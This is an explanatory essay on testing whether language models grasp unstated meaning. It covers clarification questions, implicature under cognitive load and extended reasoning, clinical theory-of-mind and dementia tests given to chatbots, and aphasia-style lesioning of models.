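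*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer preferences that an instruction leaves out. It used 290 preferences, such as where a person likes things put or in what order they like tasks done. In one of its examples, a household robot told to "prepare an apple" has to decide whether to wash it or cut it and where to put it. The models watched a few demonstrations of what the person liked and then received a new instruction that didn't state the preference. When the researchers stated the preference, the strongest models made almost no errors on one type of task. When the models had to infer it, they did much worse. Having a model put the preference into words before acting recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the models had trouble working out what the person wanted rather than planning how to do it.

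A model could pass some tests by copying what the person did last time. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) rules that out in one example, where an assistant must book a flight for a user who has never booked one through it. The user has repeatedly chosen affordable options for other things, so economy class is a sensible guess, but the assistant has no earlier booking to copy. Memory systems that retrieved or organized records of past requests did worse than giving the model the whole history. Retrieval is close to recall as defined earlier, so its weaker results here make success better evidence of inference. The inference is still uncertain, because someone who buys cheap lunches may pay for more legroom. Whether the assistant should ask before booking depends on how easily the user can change the ticket.

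### Vague requests in real conversations

All these tests use requests that researchers designed to be difficult. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 real conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with a tool that uses a language model to label conversations and reports only totals, so the Stanford researchers did not read the conversations.

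They found *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those, the user's request was vague and the model misread it. In another 18.8%, the friction was attributed to a vague request alone. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. Most of the remaining friction came from the model alone, because it lacked an ability or made up information.

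This doesn't show how often a vague request leads to trouble, because the study doesn't report how many vague requests the models handled well. There were probably many, since most users described what they wanted only in general terms. It also doesn't show that the models should have asked more often, because the definition of friction includes rounds of clarification, so a well-judged question could count as friction. The researchers tested the labels only lightly. They compared them with their own judgments on ten conversations per category, found 56% agreement, and revised the instructions until the labels matched their judgments on those ten.

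In a chat, guessing is often reasonable because the user can correct the model. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting a misunderstanding or supplying what was missing. When they tried, the conversation ended productively 61.8% of the time. But 56% of the conversations whose stakes the researchers could judge involved work that affected other people, was hard to undo or could do serious damage. In those cases, a wrong guess that the user doesn't notice can cause far more trouble than a clarifying question would.

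### What a well-judged question shows

A model can guess correctly after considering only one interpretation. A question such as "Do you mean the April draft or the May draft?" is harder to explain that way, because the model has to produce both interpretations to ask it. If it asks when both are plausible and goes ahead when only one is, that is evidence that it represents more than one reading and keeps track of whether the context has ruled any out.

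Asking for clarification may be a trained habit rather than evidence of intelligence. Developers can reward it directly, as in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), where a model earned a bonus for asking about queries that the training data marked as ambiguous. The model might learn to recognize ambiguity, or it might learn only that asking about short requests and words like "it" tends to earn the bonus. Without such training, models seem to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which ten models asked too few questions, increasingly so as conversations went on, and in which models made up missing details instead of asking for them.

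How often a model asks for clarification is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several ways of training and prompting models to ask. Some led to similar numbers of questions about vague instructions but differed substantially in how well the model judged whether a question was needed. People also learn when to ask, so a habit can come from training without being mindless. The objection that asking is just a trained habit succeeds only if the habit responds to something other than the ambiguity, which can be tested with matched pairs of clear and unclear requests.

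Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, built such pairs from data-analysis tasks. In one clear version, the model has to predict a column called "count" in bicycle-hire data. For the ambiguous version, the researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and asked for a prediction of "value". When the five models could not ask questions, they predicted the decoy in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. GPT-5.4 Nano chose the right column in 47% of them and the decoy in another 47%, so its correct choices look like luck.

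Some models identified the ambiguity in their reasoning but didn't warn the user. At most 4% of final answers flagged it in a way that would have let the user correct the model's choice. So a model may have represented both readings even if its answer doesn't mention the ambiguity.

When the researchers allowed one question, GPT-5.4's share of correct columns rose from 27% to 71%. But the models were poor at judging when to ask. Instructions that encouraged questions led them to ask about clear tasks as well, and 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions on the clear versions of the column tasks were about style. Instructions that discouraged questions led many models to guess silently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Under the discouraging instructions, it asked questions about 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and none of the clear ones, a difference that a general habit of asking can't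 produce.

The model may have learned a narrower habit of asking whenever it sees uninformative names, since every ambiguous version had columns called "val_1" and "val_2". There is some reason for doubt, because no model judged well when to ask on both this set of tasks and a second set. In the second set, the researchers left out how they would score the predictions, and GPT-5.4 asked no questions under the discouraging instructions.

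A stricter control would keep the request and the column names the same but add a note elsewhere in the data saying that "val_1" is the number of bicycles hired. A model that was asking because of the ambiguity should then stop, while one that was reacting to the names should keep asking. The tester could also vary how serious a mistake would be. In the kitchen, someone told "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" needs to ask which cabinet only if there is more than one, and even then it may be quicker to open both.

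## Comparison with people who are hurried or distracted

People make mistakes like these too. More than a quarter of the people who answered the car-wash question chose to walk, and anyone in a hurry can delete the wrong draft. Nobody concludes that they lack intelligence, so it can seem unfair to conclude it about a model that makes the same mistake. This argument has three premises:

1. People miss unstated meaning when they are tired, rushed or not paying attention.
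2. Such a mistake is weak evidence about a person's ability, because something temporary got in the way.
3. Something also gets in the way when a model makes the mistake, and the model has the ability all the same.

### Why we excuse people

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system can do, from *performance*, what it does on an occasion under particular limits. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with two students. One passes a test by cheating, and the other knows the subject but fails because of nerves. Performance can therefore overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models consider the first possibility but overlook the second.

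When we excuse the nervous student, we predict that she would pass if she were calm. If she fails again at home, with all the time she wants, nerves no longer explain the result. We likewise expect someone who said "walk" while answering emails to say "drive" when she has a quiet moment. We rarely check, because we have seen people cope with thousands of similar situations. Nobody has that experience with a new model, so any such prediction about it needs testing.

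### The same test for a model

A tester can give the model more time to reason, remove distracting details, or ask for the relevant fact separately. If the mistake disappears, the model may have the ability but have failed to use it, as hurried or distracted people sometimes do.

More time sometimes helps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before choosing a word, as many times as the tester allows. It had to complete a WinoGrande sentence in which someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. The model and the sentence stayed the same, so the early mistake came from too little computation. This is a single example, though, and the effect of more reasoning varies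 widely with the task.

The effect of removing a distracting detail is harder to interpret. In the car-wash question, the distracting detail is the short distance. When Li and colleagues increased it, models changed their answer to driving, but they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, because the longer distance was itself a reason to drive.

Models usually answer correctly when asked about the fact separately, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about the car wash and as models that had failed SaliTrap's impossible requests did. But the car-wash question tests whether a model thinks of the car without help, and a follow-up question about the car gives it that help. The person answering emails gets no such hint when she has a quiet moment. A fairer comparison is to repeat the original question under better conditions. Those results are less encouraging, since telling models to think step by step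 barely changed their selectivity on Li and colleagues' matched pairs.

### Implicature under mental load

Psychologists tested the claim about people by giving them something else to think about. De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, asked 56 psychology students whether sentences such as "Some oaks are trees" were true. All oaks are trees, so a student who takes "some" to imply "not all" will answer "false", while one who reads it literally will answer "true". Before each sentence, the students saw a pattern of dots on a three-by-three grid for just under a second, which they had to reproduce after answering. The easy patterns had three dots in a row and the hard ones had four scattered dots. Each student judged ten of these sentences with easy patterns and ten with hard ones.

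The students drew the implicature for an average of 7.89 sentences out of ten with the easy patterns and 7.32 with the hard ones, a net drop of about 32 answers out of 560. They did equally well in both conditions on ordinary true and false sentences, so they were not just answering "true" to everything. Drawing the implicature took them about 0.7 seconds longer with a hard pattern in mind than with an easy one.

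This result fits relevance theory, according to which hearers put extra effort into a remark only if its literal meaning isn't relevant enough. It counts against the linguist Stephen Levinson's claim that hearers infer "not all" automatically and need effort to cancel it. If he were right, people with less attention to spare should have drawn more implicatures.

At least three later studies found the same effect for "some", but it doesn't extend to every implicature. *Scalar inferences and cognitive load* (Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues, 2019) tested seven words on 100 people, using a wider gap between the easy and hard patterns. With the hard patterns, people drew fewer implicatures from "some", "or" and "try", but not from "might", "most", "low" or "scarce". When the researchers added data from an earlier experiment, for a total of 250 people, "might" and "most" also showed the effect,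 but "low" and "scarce" still did not.

They suggest that the effort goes into handling a negative, not into the inference itself. "Some" implies "not all", and people find negative information harder to process. Calling a battery "low" implies that it still has some charge, which is a positive conclusion. If they are right, distraction doesn't generally make it harder to work out what a speaker means. Janssens and Schaeken (2016), in *‘But’ Implicatures*, give another reason to doubt that it does. They asked people what a character would conclude from a sentence of the form "p but q", and the answers did not depend on how much people had to remember.

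The evidence on haste is weaker still. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues showed people strings of letters described by sentences such as "There is an A or a B." When a string contained both letters, anyone who took "or" to mean "not both" would reject the sentence. The rejection rate was 20% among people who saw the letters for only a second, 25% among those who could keep looking, and 48% among those who had to wait three seconds before answering. Van Tiel and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures, their own seven words, and 150 people rather than 59. They found no reliable effect of time for any word, including "or".

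The experiments give the first premise only modest support. A crying child is presumably more distracting than having to remember four dots, so everyday distraction may well do more harm. But someone who walks to the car wash has made a mistake, while a student who calls "Some oaks are trees" true has not really made one, because the sentence is literally true.

### What extended reasoning does to models

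People draw more implicatures when they have attention to spare. If reasoning time has the same effect on models, they should draw more implicatures when they reason for longer. Kou and colleagues tested this prediction and found that most of their models instead read "some" or "or" more literally with longer reasoning.

Qwen3-8B inferred "not all" from "some" more often after a little reasoning, but further reasoning reversed the effect. In one version of the experiment, the researchers ended the reasoning after 128 tokens by inserting a sentence saying that the user's time was limited. Hurried in this way, the model made the inference 37 percentage points more often than with no reasoning.

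They also tried a version of the dot-pattern experiment. They turned the models' reasoning off, put 2,048 words of unrelated text before each item, and told the models to ignore that text. Qwen3-8B then drew implicatures from words like "some" and "or" less often (14% of cases instead of 23%), but the larger Qwen3-14B drew them more often (21% instead of 15%). Ignoring a long text is also a different task from remembering a pattern, so even a consistent result would have been hard to compare with the human one.

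Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found a similar split in two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of implicatures that each model recognised.

| Model | "Some", no reasoning | "Some", reasoning | Invented dialogues, no reasoning | Invented dialogues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The differences are small, and for GPT-5.4 the drop on "some" is three items. But they agree with Kou and colleagues' results for many more models. For implicatures that depend on the situation, the comparison with a person who needs time to think is reasonable.

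Some models don't fit the pattern. Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 that Kou and colleagues tested drew more implicatures from "some" when they reasoned. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned, it drew more implicatures from logical words if the options were "yes" and "no", but fewer if it chose among three fuller answers. Much of the increase came from a growing tendency to answer "yes", which appeared even when the researchers left out the speaker's sentence.

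Reasoning can also make models worse at tracking what people believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning tended to go with wrong answers on theory-of-mind tests. Harder questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning also improved the results. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a way to justify one. According to figures that Kou and colleagues reprint from this work, removing the options raised Qwen3-8B's score on one test from 48% to 63% with reasoning, but lowered it from 56% to 51% without it.

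A lack of time or attention therefore can't explain most of the literal readings of "some". Training partly explains them. OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, took "some" to imply "not all" in 76% of sentences before it trained on examples of written-out reasoning and in 40% afterward, even though it did no reasoning during the test.

What a model reasons about matters too. In a preliminary experiment, Kou and colleagues wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning, which was about what the speaker intends to convey. Qwen3.5-9B then inferred "not all" in 45% of cases, compared with 1% when it reasoned freely. An opening sentence of the same length about careful, step-by-step reasoning raised the figure only to 12%. The effect was smaller in two other models. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the third premise, because Qwen3.5-9B could evidently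 draw an implicature that it almost never drew on its own.

### Choosing people to compare with

Whether a model does as well as people depends on which people it is compared with and how carefully they were working. In the car-wash poll, 71.5% of people correctly chose to drive, whereas the raters who checked Li and colleagues' 100 pairs chose the cautious action 96% of the time when a condition applied. A model that got 80% right would score higher than the poll respondents but lower than the raters. Most of the gap between the two groups probably comes from differences in the questions and in how carefully people answered them.

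Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues took care to find attentive people. They recruited graduates who were native English speakers and had a nearly perfect record in at least 100 earlier studies, and paid them 15 dollars an hour. They discarded the answers of anyone who failed three or more of ten attention checks. They averaged five people's ratings for each item, so one person's lapse rarely affected the result. The human scores on ImplicatureX therefore come from a small, careful panel, and a typical individual would probably score lower.

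The people on the panel also got to practise. Each first worked through six examples and had to try again after an unlikely answer, while the models received only instructions. This kind of difference can matter a lot. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received training and feedback, but the models had received neither. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better.

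The fair comparison depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to let a model answer customers' emails may reasonably compare it with busy staff. A tester who wants to find out what a model can do should compare its best performance with people's best performance. Comparing a model's best result with the average result of hurried people will make the model look more capable than it is.

### Gary Marcus's prompts

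Sometimes a bad answer is the fault of the question. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published prompts that OpenAI's early models completed badly, as evidence that the models did not understand the world. In one, a defence lawyer finds on the morning of a court hearing that his suit trousers are stained, but his bathing suit is clean, stylish and French. The prompt ends, "You decide that you should wear", and GPT-3 continued with "the bathing suit to court."

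Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of language models, gave this prompt to 15 of its annotators. Seven had the lawyer wear trousers, six had him wear the bathing suit, and two avoided the issue. The company also tried "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" and versions that replaced Trenton with Mykonos or Hamburg. Five of the 15 replies did not name the obvious language, and one completed the Mykonos version with Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. In another prompt, someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and the text stops at "My keys are now". Half of the ten replies put the keys somewhere other than the pub.

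People also give some of the answers for which they mocked the models. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Nobody from Trenton, New Jersey, boasts in English of speaking fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for how the sentence continues. When he asked a later version of GPT-3 directly where the keys would be, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. The clearer question removed the error, as we would expect with a competent person who had misunderstood the task.

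However, the annotators' answers don't show that GPT-3 was joking. One annotator wrote that the bathing suit "should be good for your career", and another hoped the judge wouldn't hold the lawyer in contempt. Both clearly knew it was the wrong thing to wear. In GPT-3's story, a bailiff then showed the lawyer into the courtroom as if nothing were unusual. The later version that Alexander tried also chose the bathing suit, but added that it would not normally be appropriate. That remark is better evidence of understanding than the choice of clothes.

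Surge AI also limited its test to prompts that invite a playful reply. In another of Marcus's examples, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top half. This wouldn't widen the doorway, and it is hard to see as a joke. The later version suggested taking the legs off the table.

### Human-centred bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that people judge models unfairly in two ways. One, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something other than the ability being tested may have caused it. The cause may be the form of the question. Some models assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", but do worse when a tester asks which sentence is better English. The model may also have too little computation, as with the glow sticks,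 or another process inside it may interfere. Researchers who trained a small network to do arithmetic found that it had developed a general method while memorised answers were still interfering with its results.

This list is useful, but it could excuse almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf guard against that by requiring the obstacle to be separate from the ability in question. For example, judging grammar aloud is separate from following it. The short distance to the car wash is not separate, because the question tests whether a model can notice the need for the car when something else suggests walking. A model or person who fails because of the distance has failed at the ability being tested.

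The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is refusing to credit a model with an ability because its method differs from people's. They argue that the ability depends on how widely the method works. A network that has learned a general way of adding can add, even if no person adds like that, but one that has memorised a long list of sums can't, because it will fail on a sum that isn't on the list.

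Similar mistakes are weak evidence of similar methods. Two people can both answer 52 when they add 27 and 35, one because she forgot to carry the one and the other because he misread 35 as 25. It would be better evidence if the same conditions made mistakes more or less common in both people and models. This mostly doesn't happen with the word "some". People interpreted it slightly more literally when they had less attention to spare, while most models interpreted it much more literally when they had more time to reason.

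A hurried person will usually give a better answer if told to slow down, but a model that reasons for longer may end up with the literal reading of "some of the tests failed", which leaves open whether they all did.

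## Tests made for patients and what they show about models

A brain injury or a mental illness can leave someone with lasting trouble working out what other people mean. Clinicians have tests for this, which AI researchers also use because they come with scoring rules and results from thousands of people. Readers may then interpret a chatbot's score as they would a patient's, taking a pass as a sign that it has the ability some patients have lost and a failure as a sign that it has their deficit.

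### The hinting task

*What Do You Have in Mind?* (Eddy, 2019), a review of such tests, describes the hinting task, which is one of the most widely used. It consists of ten short stories, each ending in a hint. In one, Rebecca's birthday is approaching and she says to her father, "I love animals, especially dogs." The examiner asks what Rebecca really means and what she wants her father to do. Someone who sees straight away that she wants a dog scores two points, and someone who sees it only after further questions scores one.

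The psychologist Rhiannon Corcoran and colleagues devised the task in the 1990s to study schizophrenia. Many studies have found that people with schizophrenia have difficulty with it, and clinical trials use it to check whether a treatment improves social understanding. Eddy lists studies in which people in a first episode of psychosis also had difficulty, but another in which they did as well as healthy people.

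The task is easy enough that most healthy adults score near the top. If they often failed it, a patient's low score would mean very little. But an easy test can't separate people who are competent from people who are very good. A model with full marks has shown that it can understand simple hints in short stories. It may still miss the hints in a long conversation, as most models did with the television dialogues in PILAPS.

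Every story also ends in a hint, so a reader who assumes that all remarks are requests will do well. Few people would have this habit, but a chatbot plausibly could, because developers train chatbots to look for things to do. The remedy is a minimal pair, which is two stories that differ in one detail. Suppose a friend in your car says, "I'm cold." If she doesn't know that the heater is broken, she is probably asking you to turn it on, but if she does know, she is only commenting.

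In *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024) gave eight stories of this kind to 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic students. Each student read one version of each story and chose between a literal paraphrase and a request.

| | Chose "request", speaker unaware of the problem | Chose "request", speaker aware of it | Difference |
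|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic students | 86.5% | 14.4% | 72.1 points |
| Non-autistic students | 82.7% | 10.6% | 72.1 points |

The last column applies the selectivity score from the car-wash studies to hints, and both groups have the same score. The autistic students did slightly worse on a false-belief test, but scores on that test didn't predict who understood the hints. The sample was small, everyone was at university, and 14 of the autistic students had diagnosed themselves, so the result may not hold for autistic people in general. It does show that a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether a particular person will understand a hint.

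### GPT-4 on five tests

The best-known study giving such tests to language models is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to Meta's Llama 2. They ran each test on each model in 15 separate chats and gave each test to about 50 people, with 1,907 people taking part once the follow-up experiments are included. For the four public tests, they also wrote new items with the same logic, in case the models had memorised the old ones.

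| Test | What the reader has to work out | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinting | What a speaker wants | Better than people | Worse |
| Irony | Whether a remark is ironic | Better than people | Worse |
| Strange stories | Why a character says something untrue or misleading | Better than people | Worse |
| False belief | Where a character will look for an object that has moved | Same as people | Same |
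| Faux pas | Whether a speaker knew that a remark would hurt | Worse than people | Better |

GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so simple recall probably doesn't explain its scores. Oddly, the weakest model beat both people and GPT-4 in the last row.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes that Jill will get some new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt but usually replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which counted as a failure. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

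Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's answers. It might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might have thought of the right explanation but been unable to rank it above the others, or it might have identified the likeliest explanation but avoided committing to it. They therefore asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 answered correctly every time. So GPT-4 could make the inference, but its answers to the original question hadn't shown this.

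Llama 2 succeeded for the opposite reason. The key question on the original test is whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no, so a model that always answers no gets full marks. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that Llama 2's lead was illusory. The clinical scoring had ranked the two models in the wrong order. That scoring works better for people because few people insist that a story leaves the matter open or assume that every speaker is ignorant.

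### False beliefs and Ullman's alterations

The most famous false-belief test is about two characters called Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in one place and leaves, and Anne moves it to another. The tester asks the child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back. To answer correctly, children have to set aside their own knowledge of where the ball is and use what Sally knows. They can usually do this from about age four.

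Every model that Strachan and colleagues tested got nearly everything right, but psychologists have published so many stories like this that a model could learn the pattern "the character looks in the old place" without tracking what anyone believes. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had tested this in 2023 by making small changes to such stories. In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should believe the label. Ullman made the bag transparent so that Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it was chocolate.

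Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a child who understands beliefs would not be confused by a transparent bag. But Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models did badly too. People may have followed the familiar script without noticing the change, or noticed it without thinking about what transparency implies. Ullman's rule would therefore count against many people who obviously understand beliefs.

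The alterations are still useful as matched controls. In a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave models credit for a false-belief story only if they also solved three matched versions in which the character's belief was true, and versions of all four with the details reversed. A model that always chose the old location would score zero. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 sets of eight stories, which is hard to explain by such a fixed rule.

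Later tests are harder, but they have not settled the question. *Explore Theory of Mind*, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues published in 2025, used a program that searches for stories a model will get wrong. On some of the resulting sets, GPT-4o scored as low as 9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored zero. These scores show that the models had serious gaps in 2025, but they are little evidence of how often the gaps matter, because the program was designed to find failures. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that longer reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a new model that solves them may have been trained on them.

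### A dementia test for chatbots

A clinical test is valid for the people on whom clinicians developed it. Within that group, a low score tends to go with a particular illness or injury and with particular difficulties in daily life. In a system with different strengths and weaknesses, a low score may have another cause, and a high score may not come with the abilities that usually accompany it.

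In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen for early dementia. Doctors usually regard a score of 26 or more out of 30 as normal. ChatGPT 4o scored 26, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All of them did badly on tasks involving space and planning. The researchers concluded that almost all the models showed signs of mild cognitive impairment and that "older" chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse.

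The paper appeared in the Christmas issue of the BMJ, which is known for playful research, and a press release from BMJ Group (2024) quotes its suggestion that neurologists may soon be treating "new, virtual patients". The scores are real, but they don't support the diagnosis.

Impairment means that someone has lost an ability. The test can detect this in one sitting because nearly every adult could once copy a cube and draw a clock face. A chatbot that works through text may never have been able to do either. Older chatbots also don't decline. GPT-4 did worse than its successor because it was an earlier model.

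The memory item has a similar problem. The patient hears a few words and has to repeat them several minutes later, which is often difficult in early Alzheimer's disease. The Gemini models failed this item. But a chatbot normally receives the earlier part of the conversation again each time it replies, so the words were probably still in the models' input, and forgetting is unlikely to explain the failure.

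The study is more useful as a list of tasks that chatbots did badly in 2024. *DiAbot*, a 2026 paper on using language models to screen people for dementia, cites the weakness in spatial tasks when discussing which parts of the screening to give to a model. That use requires no assumption about what caused the low scores. A normal score also doesn't support the same conclusions about a model as about a person. ChatGPT 4o reached the threshold, but nobody would infer that it could live independently, which is a reasonable guess about a person with the same score.

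### Abilities that come apart

Patients can also reveal which abilities depend on one another. In a *dissociation*, someone has lost one ability and kept another. One case isn't conclusive, because the lost ability may just be the more demanding of the two. The evidence is stronger if another patient shows the reverse pattern, since neither ability can then be just a harder version of the other.

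People can lose much of their language and still reason. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage. He could not produce or understand full sentences, yet he passed tests of cause and effect and of false belief. In 2005 Varley and colleagues reported on three men who had great difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic. They struggled to tell who did what to whom when either noun could be the subject, but they could do subtractions in which the order of the numbers changes the answer.

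Fluency can also be a misleading sign of how well someone understands language. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, but usually understand a good deal. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows easily but makes little sense, and comprehension is poor.

Damage to the right half of the brain can leave vocabulary and grammar largely intact while making it hard to understand more than the literal meaning. *Inference comprehension in text reading* (Silagi, Radanovic and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 people with damage on the right, 25 with damage on the left and 25 healthy people. The participants read short passages and answered questions about them. In one passage, Brigitte hears the weather report and tells herself not to forget her umbrella, and the question is whether she likes getting wet.

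| Kind of question | Healthy | Left-side damage | Right-side damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in the text (11 questions) | 10.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Answer needs everyday knowledge (18) | 14.8 | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| Answer needs logical deduction (12) | 9.7 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

Both groups of patients did nearly as well as healthy people when the text stated the answer. When they had to infer it, those with right-side damage fell much further behind, on logic as well as on everyday inference. So their problem was wider than a failure to grasp what speakers imply.

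Many people with this kind of damage have no such problem. *Exploring Pragmatic Deficits in Relation to Theory of Mind and Executive Functions* (Tsolakopoulos, Kasselimis and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 25 people who had had a stroke on the right side of the brain. Fifteen scored below the normal range, nine of them only on metaphors such as "The mother is an angel", three only on indirect requests, and three on both. All 15 also had at least a borderline weakness in theory of mind or in *executive functions*, the skills people use to hold back a first response or switch between tasks. People who scored better on one theory-of-mind test also tended to understand requests better, whereas understanding metaphors seemed to depend more on education and on the ability to suppress the literal meaning.

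The left side of the brain matters as well. Spaccavento, Caliendo and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Communication Deficit and Functional Outcome*, found few differences between 15 patients with left-side damage and seven with right-side damage, and the left-side group did worse on one test of indirect remarks. With only seven people in one group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and people with aphasia may fail a spoken test because they have trouble with the words themselves. Understanding what people imply therefore looks more like several abilities that often work together than one ability with its own place in the brain.

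### Formal and functional language ability

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues used the evidence from aphasia and brain scans to distinguish two kinds of ability in language models. *Formal* ability is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as which verb form goes with which subject. *Functional* ability is using language to get things done in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want. They judged that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal ability but inconsistent functional ability.

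Correcting "the keys is on the table" takes formal ability under this division, while realising that the speaker wants you to fetch the keys takes functional ability. Because the two abilities are distinct, good grammar is poor evidence that a model has understood a hint. People who have one ability usually have the other, so we rarely have to ask about them separately.

It is less clear that the abilities are separate inside a model. The brain scans and patients show how these abilities are organised in people, but a model learns grammar, facts and social behaviour from the same text by the same method, and it might use the same machinery for all of them. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that models may need separate mechanisms to use language as people do, but better scores on functional tests wouldn't be enough to confirm this prediction. Researchers can investigate by damaging a model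 and testing which abilities it loses.

### Damaging a model on purpose

Researchers can switch off parts of a language model and compare what it then writes with patients' speech. This has an advantage over studying strokes because researchers can choose the damage and reverse it.

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled the parts of a model that contributed most to grammar or to meaning, and reported output resembling Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Retraining the undamaged parts restored some of the lost ability. In a follow-up, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored damaged models on a standard aphasia test. Scores fell further when the researchers damaged parts linked to one kind of aphasia than when they damaged the same number of parts chosen at random.

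Under the test's rules, a person who scores below 93.8 out of 100 has aphasia. After the researchers dropped the items that need pictures or objects and rescaled the rest, the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. These scores are within about a point of the cut-off, which suggests that the cut-off means little for models.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared in October, is the most thorough study of this kind so far. It used 11 models and recordings of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers trained a program to sort transcripts into healthy speech, different kinds of aphasia, and "model scrambles", the loops and stray symbols that broken models often produce but patients don't. They then searched each model for a damaging combination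 of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another:

1. They switched off each head separately and noted how aphasic the resulting story looked to the sorting program.
2. They switched off more and more heads together, starting with the most effective, until the program classed the story as the intended kind of aphasia.
3. They switched heads back on wherever the story kept its classification without them.

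The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. After losing 101 attention heads, one Llama 2 model could still confirm that it knew the Cinderella story but produced little more than "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

In the crucial test, models damaged to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia showed the intended kind in only one of 184 answers to new prompts. A person with Broca's aphasia, by contrast, speaks haltingly whether the subject is Cinderella or sandwiches. The damage made the models' language worse in general, and they answered a median of four out of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 before. The search had found damage that made the sorting program classify one particular answer as the intended aphasia.

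The sets of heads damaged to produce the two kinds of aphasia also overlapped, typically sharing more than half the heads of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance. The paper describes language functions as heavily entangled, yet possible to isolate in particular circuits. Its results support the entanglement much better than the isolation. They don't show a dissociation like the one between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in people, where one function can survive while the other fails across many situations.

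A gentler method worked better than damaging the models. The researchers recorded a model's average internal activity while it read patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The intended kind of aphasia then carried over to new prompts. The sorting program found it in 67 of 153 answers, compared with one of 139 from the same models after damage. Two experts who labelled the answers also usually saw the intended kind when the output wasn't scrambled.

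This shows that the models represent something about how each kind of aphasia sounds, but not that they had lost grammar or meaning. An actor can learn to speak like a patient without having had a stroke, and the method may likewise have pushed the models towards a style they had just read.

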